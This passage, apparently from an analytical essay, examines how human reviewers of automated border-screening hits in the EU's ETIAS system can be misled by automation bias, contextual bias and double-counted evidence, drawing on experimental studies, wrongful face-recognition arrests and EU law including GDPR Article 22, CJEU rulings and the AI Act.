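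The man was in prison at the time of the robbery and could not have committed it, but 22 people accused him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison but missed the date. A busy reviewer could misread a hit in the same way, for example by taking a Eurodac entry for a sign of crime.

The study has other limits. The participants had no training in comparing faces, and 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes in a six-item check on what they had seen. The researchers never included the real culprit, so they couldn't test whether the extra information would have helped people find him. They used only white faces in the task with confidence scores and only black faces in the task with personal facts. About 69% of the participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. The personal facts may therefore have influenced accusations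 more because the faces were harder to tell apart, not because facts are more persuasive than scores.

Professionals might do better, since Stewart and Kukucka report that trained facial examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. But in the only direct comparison of experts and novices they knew of, misleading information about a mock crime scene influenced experienced investigators as much as students.

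Contextual bias can arise even when a suspect has no criminal record. *A Biased Opinion* cites research which found that people are more likely to judge that a fingerprint matches if the suspect fits the stereotype for the crime. Similarly, if João fitted a screening rule, the hit could make a reviewer more willing to believe that he was the smuggler.

### When several signals share a source

The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested correlation neglect directly in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants had to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was partly right and partly random. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate, followed by three reports that each averaged it with one of the others:

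- A
- (A + B) / 2
- (A + C) / 2
- (A + D) / 2

The researchers explained this arrangement to the participants, who could therefore recover the original estimates. If A is 400 and the second report is 250, B must be 100, because 100 and 400 average 250.

Suppose A is 400, B is 100, C is 0 and D is 100. The four original estimates average 150, but the four reports are 400, 250, 200 and 250, which average 275. Averaging the reports gives A a weight of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%. If A is far too high, the average will be too high as well.

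Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most could do the arithmetic, but many did not think to look for the original estimates when the problem became moderately complicated. Participants did much better when the researchers drew their attention to the overlap.

João's passport record is like A, and his refusal at Lisbon airport is like a report that repeats A. His reviewer is in a worse position than the participants, because nobody tells the reviewer how the hits are related. The reviewer has to suspect a connection and then look for it in dates and reason codes. If the file contains no such clues, a reviewer who counts the hits separately isn't really reasoning badly, but the estimate will still be wrong.

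The experiment used numbers, but a reviewer reads words. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) is closer to the reviewer's situation because its participants read several reports that supported the same claim. They were equally confident whether the reports drew on different original sources or all drew on one, even immediately after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

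Desai, Xie and Hayes challenged this result in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). They suspected that participants had been unsure whether the different sources were independent. When they made the independence clear, people generally trusted separate sources more than one repeated source. Their results fit well with those of Enke and Zimmermann. People can allow for shared sources, but many need someone to point out which signals are independent.

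### When reviewers resist the computer

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that professionals can resist a wrong score. Call workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that the authorities would have to remove a child from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

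The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated these scores and checked what the workers had done. Workers, who didn't know about the fault, chose to investigate 66% of all the cases that the screen showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it showed as mandatory by mistake.

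The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the others. When the displayed score was too high, their correction was clear only at the top of the scale. False hits and record errors make a traveller look too dangerous, so the evidence that reviewers notice wrong scores is weakest for the kind of mistake that would harm João.

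The 57% is also hard to interpret. Workers investigated about 45% of all cases, so they still investigated wrongly flagged ones more often than average. The flag may have influenced them, or those cases may have been riskier than most. The researchers could not rerun the calls without the flag to find out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did so well because they had heard the caller's account, could look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer at a border agency may have none of these advantages. Much of what an ETIAS reviewer knows about a traveller's risk may come from the hits.

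Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public officials' work and did not find it. Their paper *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other information that could contradict it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the experiments, two of which studied the general public (605 and 904 people) and one civil servants (1,345 people).

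Howard and colleagues also found that volunteers responded in the same way to computer and human advisers. But comparing the two can only show whether people favour the machine, not whether they trust both too much.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their second study, participants were more likely to act on an unfavourable prediction about a teacher if the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible,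 but the study had no comparison group from before the scandal.

Judges seem to resist risk scores too. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were not significantly more or less accurate than those of judges who did not see it. In Virginia, a similar score influenced sentences less over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far, mostly from a few tools in the United States, does not suggest that judges rely too much on these scores.

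The evidence from judges and call workers is probably more reassuring about risk scores than about hits. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks whose answers can be checked, such as diagnosing a patient or a fault in an aircraft. People more often distrust algorithms that predict human behaviour. A hit showing that a passport is stolen or that a man is in the Europol file looks like a fact someone has checked. A reviewer who would question a risk score of 18 out of 20 might not think to question a match on a passport number.

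Reviewers' working conditions probably also matter. Earlier research has linked overreliance to complex tasks and time pressure, and has found less automation bias among people who have to answer for their decisions. ETIAS reviewers must record their reasons, which may help, but they will work to a short deadline.

### What the number of hits might do

None of the experiments described here compared reviewers who saw one hit on a person with reviewers who saw several. The closest ones compared candidate lists of different lengths. Dror and Wertheim found that fingerprint examiners missed the correct print about as often in lists of 20 as in lists of 10, although they spent less time on each comparison in the longer lists. Carragher and Hancock cite a study of faces in which both novices and professionals made more errors as the list grew.

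A longer candidate list differs, however, from a longer list of hits on one traveller. Twenty candidates are mostly alternatives to one another, because only one of them can have left the fingerprint, so accepting one rules out the rest. João's three hits are all about him, and accepting one doesn't clear him of the others. More candidates can tire or confuse an examiner, but more hits can also persuade a reviewer that the traveller is a risk.

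Reviewers may not add up hits. Judges often say they weigh many factors, but their decisions suggest that they use only a few. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule with two factors best matched how about three-quarters of the participants decided. A reviewer who works this way might look at the most serious hit and largely ignore the rest, like a system that counts only the highest score. That habit would protect many travellers from double counting, but it could make the reviewer miss somebody like Anis Amri.

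If reviewers add up hits, the experiments on correlation neglect suggest that many will count copies of the same record as separate evidence, especially when the file doesn't show where each record came from. Automation bias would make them less likely to question the first record, and contextual bias could make a doubtful match look more convincing beside a serious one. These effects would probably reinforce one another in a file like João's, but their combined size is unknown because the experiments measured them separately and in different tasks.

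Researchers could test this with trained reviewers and four versions of the same invented file. The first would contain one hit, the second three hits from separate events, and the third three hits from a single record. The fourth would be the same as the third, plus a note that the hits share a source. Reviewers who neglect correlation would rate the second and third files as equally dangerous, and if they rated the fourth lower than the third, that would show the note helped. To measure contextual bias, the researchers could replace a link to organised crime with an old overstay and see whether reviewers became less willing to accept an unrelated name match. A border agency could run the experiment with its own staff before it switched on a new database, because it would know the right answer for every invented file.

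## How a first judgement shapes later evidence and later reviewers

João's reviewer is one of several officials who may handle his case, and each can leave an opinion for the next. Someone checks the hits before the reviewer sees them, and someone may interview João. If the reviewer refuses him and he appeals, another official reads the whole file.

Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, distinguishes two ways bias can spread through a case like this. In a bias cascade, the same misleading information, X, reaches officials A, B and C in turn and influences each of them. In a bias snowball, each official also adds their own distorted judgement, so A is exposed to X, B to X and A's opinion, and C to X and the opinions of both A and B.

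The table follows João's stolen-passport hit through five stages, with invented reactions.

| Stage | Bias cascade | Bias snowball |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The passport appears as stolen | The passport appears as stolen |
| Verifying officer | Sees the passport hit and finds the match with the smuggler more convincing | Does the same, and notes "probably the same man" |
| Deciding officer | Sees the passport hit and becomes more suspicious | Sees the hit and the note, and writes that João may belong to a smuggling ring |
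| Interview | The interviewer sees the passport hit and doubts João's answers | The interviewer reads both opinions, asks about smugglers instead of the passport, and records that João seemed evasive |
| Appeal | The appeal official sees the passport hit | The appeal official sees the hit, two opinions and a record of an evasive interview |

Correcting the passport number on the morning of the appeal, if Brazil did so, would remove most of the problem in the cascade. In the snowball, the two opinions and the interview record would still be in the file, and an official might not realise that they depended on the passport. Rahinah Ibrahim's file in the United States grew in a similar way when her revoked visa and the warning that followed became new reasons to suspect her.

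Irrelevant information does reach people who don't need it. Dror cites research that found more than 40% of formal requests for a fingerprint comparison mentioned the suspect's criminal history. People at later stages can also influence earlier work, for example when prosecutors ask an expert to reconsider a conclusion or reword a report. Dror believes that bias often snowballs in criminal justice, but supports this with examples and separate experiments, not a count of cases.

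### Why a second opinion may add little

Dror compares the stages of a case to slices of Swiss cheese, using a model from accident investigation. Each stage is a safeguard with holes, and an error gets through only if the holes line up. That is unlikely when the safeguards work independently, but much more likely when each official has read the previous official's conclusion.

Suppose an officer checks 1,000 false hits and wrongly confirms 100 of them. A second officer then checks those 100. If the second officer doesn't know the first one's decision and also wrongly confirms 10% of them, 10 false hits remain. If the second officer sees that they were marked "confirmed" and agrees in 80% of cases, 80 remain. These figures are made up, but they illustrate how much the second check can depend on whether the officer knows the first decision.

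The second officer's agreement also has a likelihood ratio. If an officer working alone confirms 95% of correct matches and 10% of false hits, agreement has a ratio of 9.5. If an officer who knows the first officer's decision confirms 99% of correct matches and 80% of the false hits that officer confirmed, the ratio is about 1.2. An appeal official who reads "two officers confirmed this match" cannot tell which ratio applies.

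A court in Oregon applied this reasoning to firearms evidence in April 2024. A second examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusion while knowing what it was. According to Dror, the court found "reasons to question the value of the verifier's conclusion" and did not allow the prosecution to present the verification.

An official who has read the first opinion can still catch a misread date or a missing document. Hiding that opinion would not have helped with João's passport, because ten officers working separately would all have confirmed that the number matched.

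### Evidence that changes other evidence

A first judgement can also change how the same person sees later evidence. Steve Charman and colleagues studied this with 89 American police officers, who averaged 20 years' experience, and 227 students. According to FIU News' *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), participants read about a crime and saw evidence that incriminated the suspect, cleared them or did neither. They estimated how likely the suspect was to be guilty, then assessed four more pieces of evidence: an alibi, an informant's testimony, a handwriting comparison, and a comparison of the suspect with a composite picture of the criminal.

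The more strongly the officers believed in the suspect's guilt at the start, the more they trusted the informant and the more similar the handwriting and faces looked to them. Trusting the informant more could be reasonable, since a statement that fits other evidence is more likely to be true, but a suspect's probable guilt doesn't make two handwriting samples more alike. The link between belief and ratings may also partly reflect that some officers are generally more suspicious than others.

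Rassin (2017), in *Initial evidence for the assimilation hypothesis*, had 84 professional judges read about a burglary in which someone stole €75,000 from a storage facility. The evidence was the suspect's DNA, a witness who picked him out of a line-up, and a confession. The suspect said he had recently been there as a customer, which weakened the DNA evidence. The only difference between the judges' versions was whether the DNA came first or last. The judges rated the strength of each item from 0 to 100 as independent evidence, so the DNA should not have affected their rating of the witness.

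Judges who already knew about the DNA rated the line-up identification as stronger, by 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. Knowing about the DNA had no clear effect on how they rated the confession, which came next. When Rassin repeated the experiment with 57 students, knowing about the DNA raised their ratings of both the identification (by 1.0 standard deviations) and the confession (by 1.14).

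Rassin also asked the students for a verdict once both groups had seen the same evidence. Of those who had read about the DNA first, 96% would have convicted the suspect, compared with 53% of those who had read about it last. The difference is large, but the groups had only 25 and 32 people, so the true effect may well be smaller.

In a third experiment, Rassin gave 53 judges a murder case in which the only fingerprints on the knife belonged to the suspect. Some of the judges also learned that she had a psychopathic personality. These judges rated the fingerprint evidence 11 points higher, and the share who would convict her was 33 percentage points higher. They had read about the fingerprints before her personality, so new information can apparently change how people judge evidence they have already seen. If the same is true of hits, a later stolen-passport report could make an earlier name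 match look stronger.

A belief can also affect which evidence enters the file. Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, gave each of 105 Dutch criminal judges one of two versions of a case file. The versions differed in details that proved nothing, such as the suspect's facial appearance. These details affected how convinced the judges were of his guilt and their preference for further investigations that might confirm it. A reviewer who already suspects João of smuggling might ask for the names of his contacts in Lisbon and never ask the Brazilian authorities about the passport.

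Early evidence does not always have the most influence, however. *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 407 law students received incriminating and exonerating evidence about a murder in different orders. The latest evidence influenced their estimates of guilt the most, although the researchers had expected the earliest to. But *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students playing jurors tended to stick to a tentative verdict they had given earlier. Late evidence may therefore have less influence on an official who has already written down an opinion, but neither experiment tested this.

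### When a risk label did not change the verdict

In three experiments, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025, *Justice at Risk*) found that a label such as "high risk" had no effect on people's willingness to convict. This suggests that not all alarming information about a person changes how people judge the rest of a file.

The question matters in Belgium and the Netherlands because the court file there can include a prediction of whether the defendant will reoffend, and judges or jurors can learn of it before they decide on guilt. American courts typically consider such predictions only after a guilty verdict. The prediction may help a court choose a sentence, but it should not affect its decision about what the defendant did.

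Participants read about a man accused of a beating that left a stranger paralysed and unable to speak. He said he had gone straight home. The researchers made the evidence against him inconclusive. It consisted of statements by his friends and the victim's girlfriend, and her hesitant identification of him in a photo line-up. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version with no risk information, a low-risk assessment or a high-risk assessment. The table shows the share who found him guilty.

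| Risk information | Belgian students (368) | Dutch students (236) | Belgians eligible for jury service (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Low risk | 70.2% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| High risk | 79.3% | 58.7% | 40.9% |

None of the differences between the risk groups was statistically significant, and they did not point in a consistent direction. The Dutch students and the potential jurors also rated how incriminating the witness statements and the line-up identification were. The risk assessment made no clear difference to these ratings either. Among the Dutch students, for example, the identification scored 6.2 out of 10 in both risk groups and 6.4 in the group without risk information.

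The label did affect how believable the defendant seemed. The Belgian students, the only group asked about this, rated the credibility of his claim of innocence at 4.22 out of 10 when he was labelled low-risk, 3.28 when he was labelled high-risk and 3.50 when they had no risk information. The high-risk and no-information ratings did not differ significantly, so the low-risk label helped him but the high-risk label did little or no harm. Students who found his claim more credible were also more likely to acquit him, but the label's effect on credibility was too small, or the experiment too imprecise, for a clear difference in verdicts to appear.

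The experiments are good evidence against a high-risk label having a huge effect on verdicts, but they don't rule out a moderate one. De Beuf and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 300 participants to detect an effect as large as one in an earlier study. Only the first experiment had that many, although the other two had 311 between them and gave the same result when combined. Even the first experiment's results were compatible with anything from a drop of about a fifth in the odds of a guilty verdict to odds two and a half times as high.

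The researchers suggest that the label may have had little effect because it came at the end, after participants had made up their minds about the evidence. This is possible, but the information about psychopathy in Rassin's murder case also came after the evidence and still influenced judges, and Maegherman and colleagues found that late evidence had the most influence. A short paragraph predicting future violence may simply be weak information, or people may be able to keep a prediction separate from a question about the past. De Beuf and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch experiment that found fewer guilty verdicts when a psychological report included risk information (80%) than when it did not (94%).

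João's reviewer has a different task. The participants could set the label aside because future risk had nothing to do with whether the man committed the assault, but the reviewer has to judge future risk, so the hits are supposed to count. The participants also had witness statements to consider, while João's file contains little except the hits that led the reviewer to open it. And each participant saw at most one label, not several that seemed to confirm one another. The null result is a good reason to doubt that one alarming label will distort how people judge all the other evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about a file that starts with three hits.

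The effect of the low-risk label may be more useful. If it also occurs in border checks, a file that showed the nine searches with no hits for João could make his explanation of the passport report more believable. Someone would have to test this with reviewers, since the effect comes from one experiment with students.

### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a face recognition system returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested him without corroborating evidence, and clearing his name took two years.

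The Federation of American Scientists' account of Gatlin's case is evidence that police relied too much on a match, but not that the match misled a witness, because it does not describe how the match affected any later identification of him. It does report that in some cases suggestive remarks by police have prompted witnesses to confirm a face recognition result. A prosecutor could then present the match and the witness's identification as two pieces of evidence, even though the witness had mostly repeated the match.

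Even a perfectly fair line-up can't make the witness fully independent of the software. As with a fingerprint search, the software picks out an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, and the witness may pick him from the line-up for the same reason. A witness who recognised the culprit's voice, or a phone record that placed the suspect elsewhere, would be a much better check.

Police sometimes have such a check and disregard it. After another false match, they held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the carjacker was not pregnant.

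As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, most of them of Black people. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only mistakes that were discovered and documented. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of arrests that followed such matches. New York's police alone made 2,878 in their first five years of using the technology. Face recognition has also helped to find missing children and trafficking victims, so the wrongful arrests are a stronger argument for checking matches properly than for never searching.

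### When background information helps

Some researchers defend the use of background information because it can make an expert's conclusion more accurate, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 that a suspect left a fingerprint at a crime scene. The resemblance between the prints has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a witness who saw the suspect there adds a separate ratio of 5. An examiner who considers only the prints arrives at odds of 20 to 100, or a probability of about 17%. Including the witness brings the odds to even, or 50%, which is the better estimate.

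The double counting begins when the examiner reports that estimate as if it came from the prints. The court is told that the fingerprint evidence has a ratio of 100, then hears the witness and multiplies by 5 again. The odds become 5 to 1, and the probability rises to 83% without any new evidence. If another official treated the court's conclusion as a new starting point and counted the witness a third time, the probability would reach 96%.

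*The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with bite marks. If DNA evidence influences the examiner who compares the bite marks, the court receives the DNA evidence twice, once directly and once through the examiner's opinion. Similarly, João's passport report could enter the final decision once as a hit and again through an officer's opinion that he is probably the smuggler.

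Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a rule from the US National Commission on Forensic Science to decide which information an examiner needs. Information is relevant to a comparison if it changes how probable the observed similarities are when the two items have the same source, or when they have different sources. The shape of the surface a fingerprint came from is relevant, because a curve can distort the print. A suspect's confession is irrelevant to the comparison, even if it is strong evidence of guilt. By this test, an officer comparing João with the man in the Europol file should know how common João's name is, but not that his passport is listed as stolen.

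Thompson then models what happens when irrelevant information makes an examiner easier to convince. In the model, the examiner rates how similar two prints look and reports an identification if the rating exceeds a threshold. Pairs from the same finger usually get higher ratings than pairs from different fingers, but the ratings overlap. Thompson sets the average rating for different fingers at 0 and uses the standard deviation of those ratings as the unit. On this scale, data from a large test of fingerprint examiners give an average of 3.52 for pairs from the same finger and an identification threshold of 2.97.

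At that threshold, an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 reduces the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2.00 reduces it to about 39. The ratio falls because false identifications rise about fifteenfold from a very low rate, while correct identifications also increase but were already too common to double.

To see how this might affect verdicts, Thompson adds an eyewitness who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect, and in half of the cases where the witness does but the examiner is unsure. It acquits everyone else. The last three columns show the score per 100 cases. A correct verdict earns 1 point, acquitting a guilty person loses 1 and convicting an innocent person loses 10.

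| Identification threshold | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Score if 10% are guilty | Score if 50% are guilty | Score if 90% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 33 | 40 | 47 |

Lowering the threshold from 3.00 to 2.00 increases convictions of guilty people but almost quadruples an innocent person's risk of conviction. The lower threshold gives a better overall score if 90% of suspects are guilty, but a much worse one if only 10% are.

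Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, present the model as an answer to the claim that background information improves decisions. But Thompson's results partly support that claim. An examiner who could reliably tell strong cases from weak ones, and lowered the threshold only in the strong ones, might improve the overall results. Thompson doubts that examiners can do this, because they learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, who may give them an incomplete or slanted account. The model also doesn't establish how far thresholds move, since little is known about how examiners set them in actual cases.

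Border screening is a more extreme case of the column with few guilty people. With one dangerous applicant in 10,000, even a small rise in the rate of false matches affects far more harmless travellers than dangerous ones. A refused holiday is much less serious than a wrongful conviction, so a border agency might reasonably choose a low threshold. But it would then know how many false matches to expect and could tell its reviewers how little a match proves. If each verifying officer instead lowers the threshold after reading something alarming in the file, the reviewer still sees "match" and doesn't know that it is now weaker evidence.

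## What the law requires of human review

European lawmakers address the risk of wrong hits mainly by requiring a person to examine them, but the laws differ in how much that person has to do. Data protection law requires someone to take part in the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has set standards for how officials check hits on airline passengers. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties about training and automation bias, most of which do not apply yet.

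### Decisions a computer may not make alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and includes safeguards. Similar rules apply to police forces and to the EU's own agencies. ETIAS follows this pattern, since its computer can approve an application alone but only an official can refuse one.

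The rule would achieve little if an official could satisfy it by clicking "refuse" whenever the computer finds a hit. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities therefore said that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

The CJEU considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency would explain only its general method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

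The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law. The lender officially made the decision, but only SCHUFA could explain the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

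João could try the same argument if Portugal refused almost everyone with a hit in Europol's data. The argument would probably be stronger if the hit came from a screening rule, which predicts behaviour as a credit score does, than if it came from a match with a record. Portugal could reply that the ETIAS regulation authorises the procedure and includes safeguards. No court has had to decide this, because no country has refused anyone under ETIAS.

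A high refusal rate would also be ambiguous evidence. Two national units could each receive 1,000 confirmed hits and refuse 950 applicants, even if staff in one read the underlying records and ask for documents while staff in the other simply follow the computer. Both units "draw strongly" on the hits if judged only by refusal rate, but only the first is likely to notice a mistake like the one on João's passport.

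### How officials must check passenger hits

EU law already required staff to review every hit on an airline passenger individually and by non-automated means, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022) the CJEU upheld it but described in more detail what the review must involve:

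- The unit that checks hits needs clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying them.
- It may pass a hit on only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime.
- If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's result.
- Patterns used to flag passengers must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against.

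The second requirement involves much more than an identity check. João's passport number matches the Interpol entry exactly, but a reviewer applying this test would also have to ask whether the entry makes him a suspect in a serious crime. The fourth requirement comes closest to making reviewers count evidence of innocence, but it concerns patterns and does not oblige them to count database searches that found nothing.

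According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-817/19* (2022), the court also limited automated checks of passenger data to databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for or have under alert. It barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human review, partly because nobody may be able to explain why such a system flagged a passenger, which would make the result hard to challenge.

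*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the ruling for trusting human review too much. EDRi doubts that any police database can meet the court's condition that entries rest on "objective and non-discriminatory factors". It also considers a system unfit for its purpose if it is wrong about five of every six people it flags. The court took the same figure as a reason to demand careful checks.

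The ruling applies directly to passenger data, not to ETIAS. But it rests partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to both. Karaiskou and Vavoula use the ruling as a standard for judging ETIAS.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classifies AI systems that assess the security, migration or health risk of people entering the EU as high-risk. The makers of these systems must design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. An agency that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

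These duties leave much of the problem unaddressed. An official can know about automation bias and still count João's refusal as separate from the passport report. The act does require makers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased results become new data. In those systems, the rule could help when earlier suspicion raises a score, but it would not cover the points that Los Angeles police added by hand.

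If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by comparing a face in surveillance footage with a database, the act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before the authority can act on it. The requirement does not cover a system that only confirms that a traveller is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The authorities covered here would use such searches in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

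The act also does not specify whether the second person may know what the first concluded. "Separately" suggests that they should work independently, but two officials could check a match separately after reading the same alarming file. The rule would not help João anyway, because ETIAS takes no photographs or fingerprints.

It is uncertain whether ETIAS counts as AI. Karaiskou and Vavoula note that the term never appears in the laws governing the EU's databases. But they cite an unpublished report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, which describes how AI tools could search travel statistics for patterns of risk. The AI Act might apply to a screening rule produced that way, but probably not to a simple comparison of passport numbers.

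Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The delay includes law enforcement systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the provision that sets a separate date for AI components of the EU's large databases.

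| High-risk AI system | Date by which it must comply |
|---|---|
| Component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Other system for public authorities, in service before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| System that enters service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |

The end-of-2030 deadline covers only those AI components of the large databases that are in service before August 2027, although Karaiskou and Vavoula describe it as applying to all of them. The launch date of ETIAS could therefore matter a great deal. Any AI components it has will have more than three years to comply if they enter service in July 2027, but will have to comply immediately if they enter service in December 2027. Components that start between those dates seem to fall under the second row.

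The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but it too applies only from the later dates.

### Is the review real?

Gugliotta and Elbi argue in *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?* (2024) that automation could in effect make the decisions in ETIAS and the revised visa system, although lawmakers designed both to support officials. They worry that caseworkers will gradually question the computer's recommendations less. They therefore read Article 22 as prohibiting decisions with meaningless human involvement as well as those with none.

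Both systems' regulations ban automatic refusals based on a screening rule and require officials to "individually assess" the risks "in all cases". An official who refused every applicant with a certain hit would be breaking the law, whatever the computer recommended.

Karaiskou and Vavoula reply that officials need not cite facts beyond the hit or use the standard criteria common in immigration decisions. An official could write that João poses a security risk because he matches a Europol record, and it would be hard to prove that no assessment took place.

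Their own description of the ETIAS refusal form weakens this objection. The form has a free-text box in which the national unit must give the facts and reasoning behind its decision. An official who merely repeated the name of the hit might also fail to comply with a 2020 CJEU judgment on visas, *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, which requires authorities to give the essence of their reasons as well as the legal ground. The law thus requires more than ticking a box, but it is not clear how much more, and the effect in practice will depend on what officials write.

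Karaiskou and Vavoula have a stronger case when they argue that applicants may be unable to trace a hit. The ETIAS form has specific boxes for an entry ban in SIS, a SIS report of a lost or stolen passport, and another country's objection. For other hits, the official can tick "security risk" and give details in the free-text box. João's passport report is in Interpol's database, not SIS, so he might never learn that his passport was the problem unless the official mentions it. Someone who fits a screening rule will not be able to look up the rule either, because the authorities will keep the rules secret to stop people from evading them.

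Visa applicants may learn even less. Their refusal form has 17 boxes, and Karaiskou and Vavoula identify four that could conceal a screening-rule hit, including "reasonable doubts" about whether the applicant would leave. The space for additional remarks appears optional. Authorities can also withhold information about the reasoned opinions that specialist staff write on the most sensitive hits. If the staff treated three related hits as independent, the applicant might have no way to point out the mistake.

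### Watchlists in the United States

American agencies usually need reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism to put someone on the central terrorist watchlist. Government guidance from 2013, leaked in 2014, described this as more than a hunch, although agencies did not need concrete facts. Under the guidance, agencies also should not automatically dismiss information because it came from a single source, such as a social media post. One report could therefore put a person in a database that feeds several other watchlists. The standard has exceptions, including a secret one that officials used for Rahinah Ibrahim.

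Travellers who have repeated problems can apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for redress. DHS can give them a number to include in airline bookings, which helps staff tell them apart from people with similar names. The number is a sensible remedy for false hits, but it does not correct record errors.

Redress for people on the no-fly list has improved somewhat. After a federal court in Oregon found the procedure unconstitutional in 2014, the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents whom it had stopped from boarding whether they were on the list. It also offered them a summary of its reasons where it considered this safe. Other travellers normally receive a letter that neither confirms nor denies that they are on a watchlist. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a man to continue his lawsuit even though the government had taken him off the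 no-fly list, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons.

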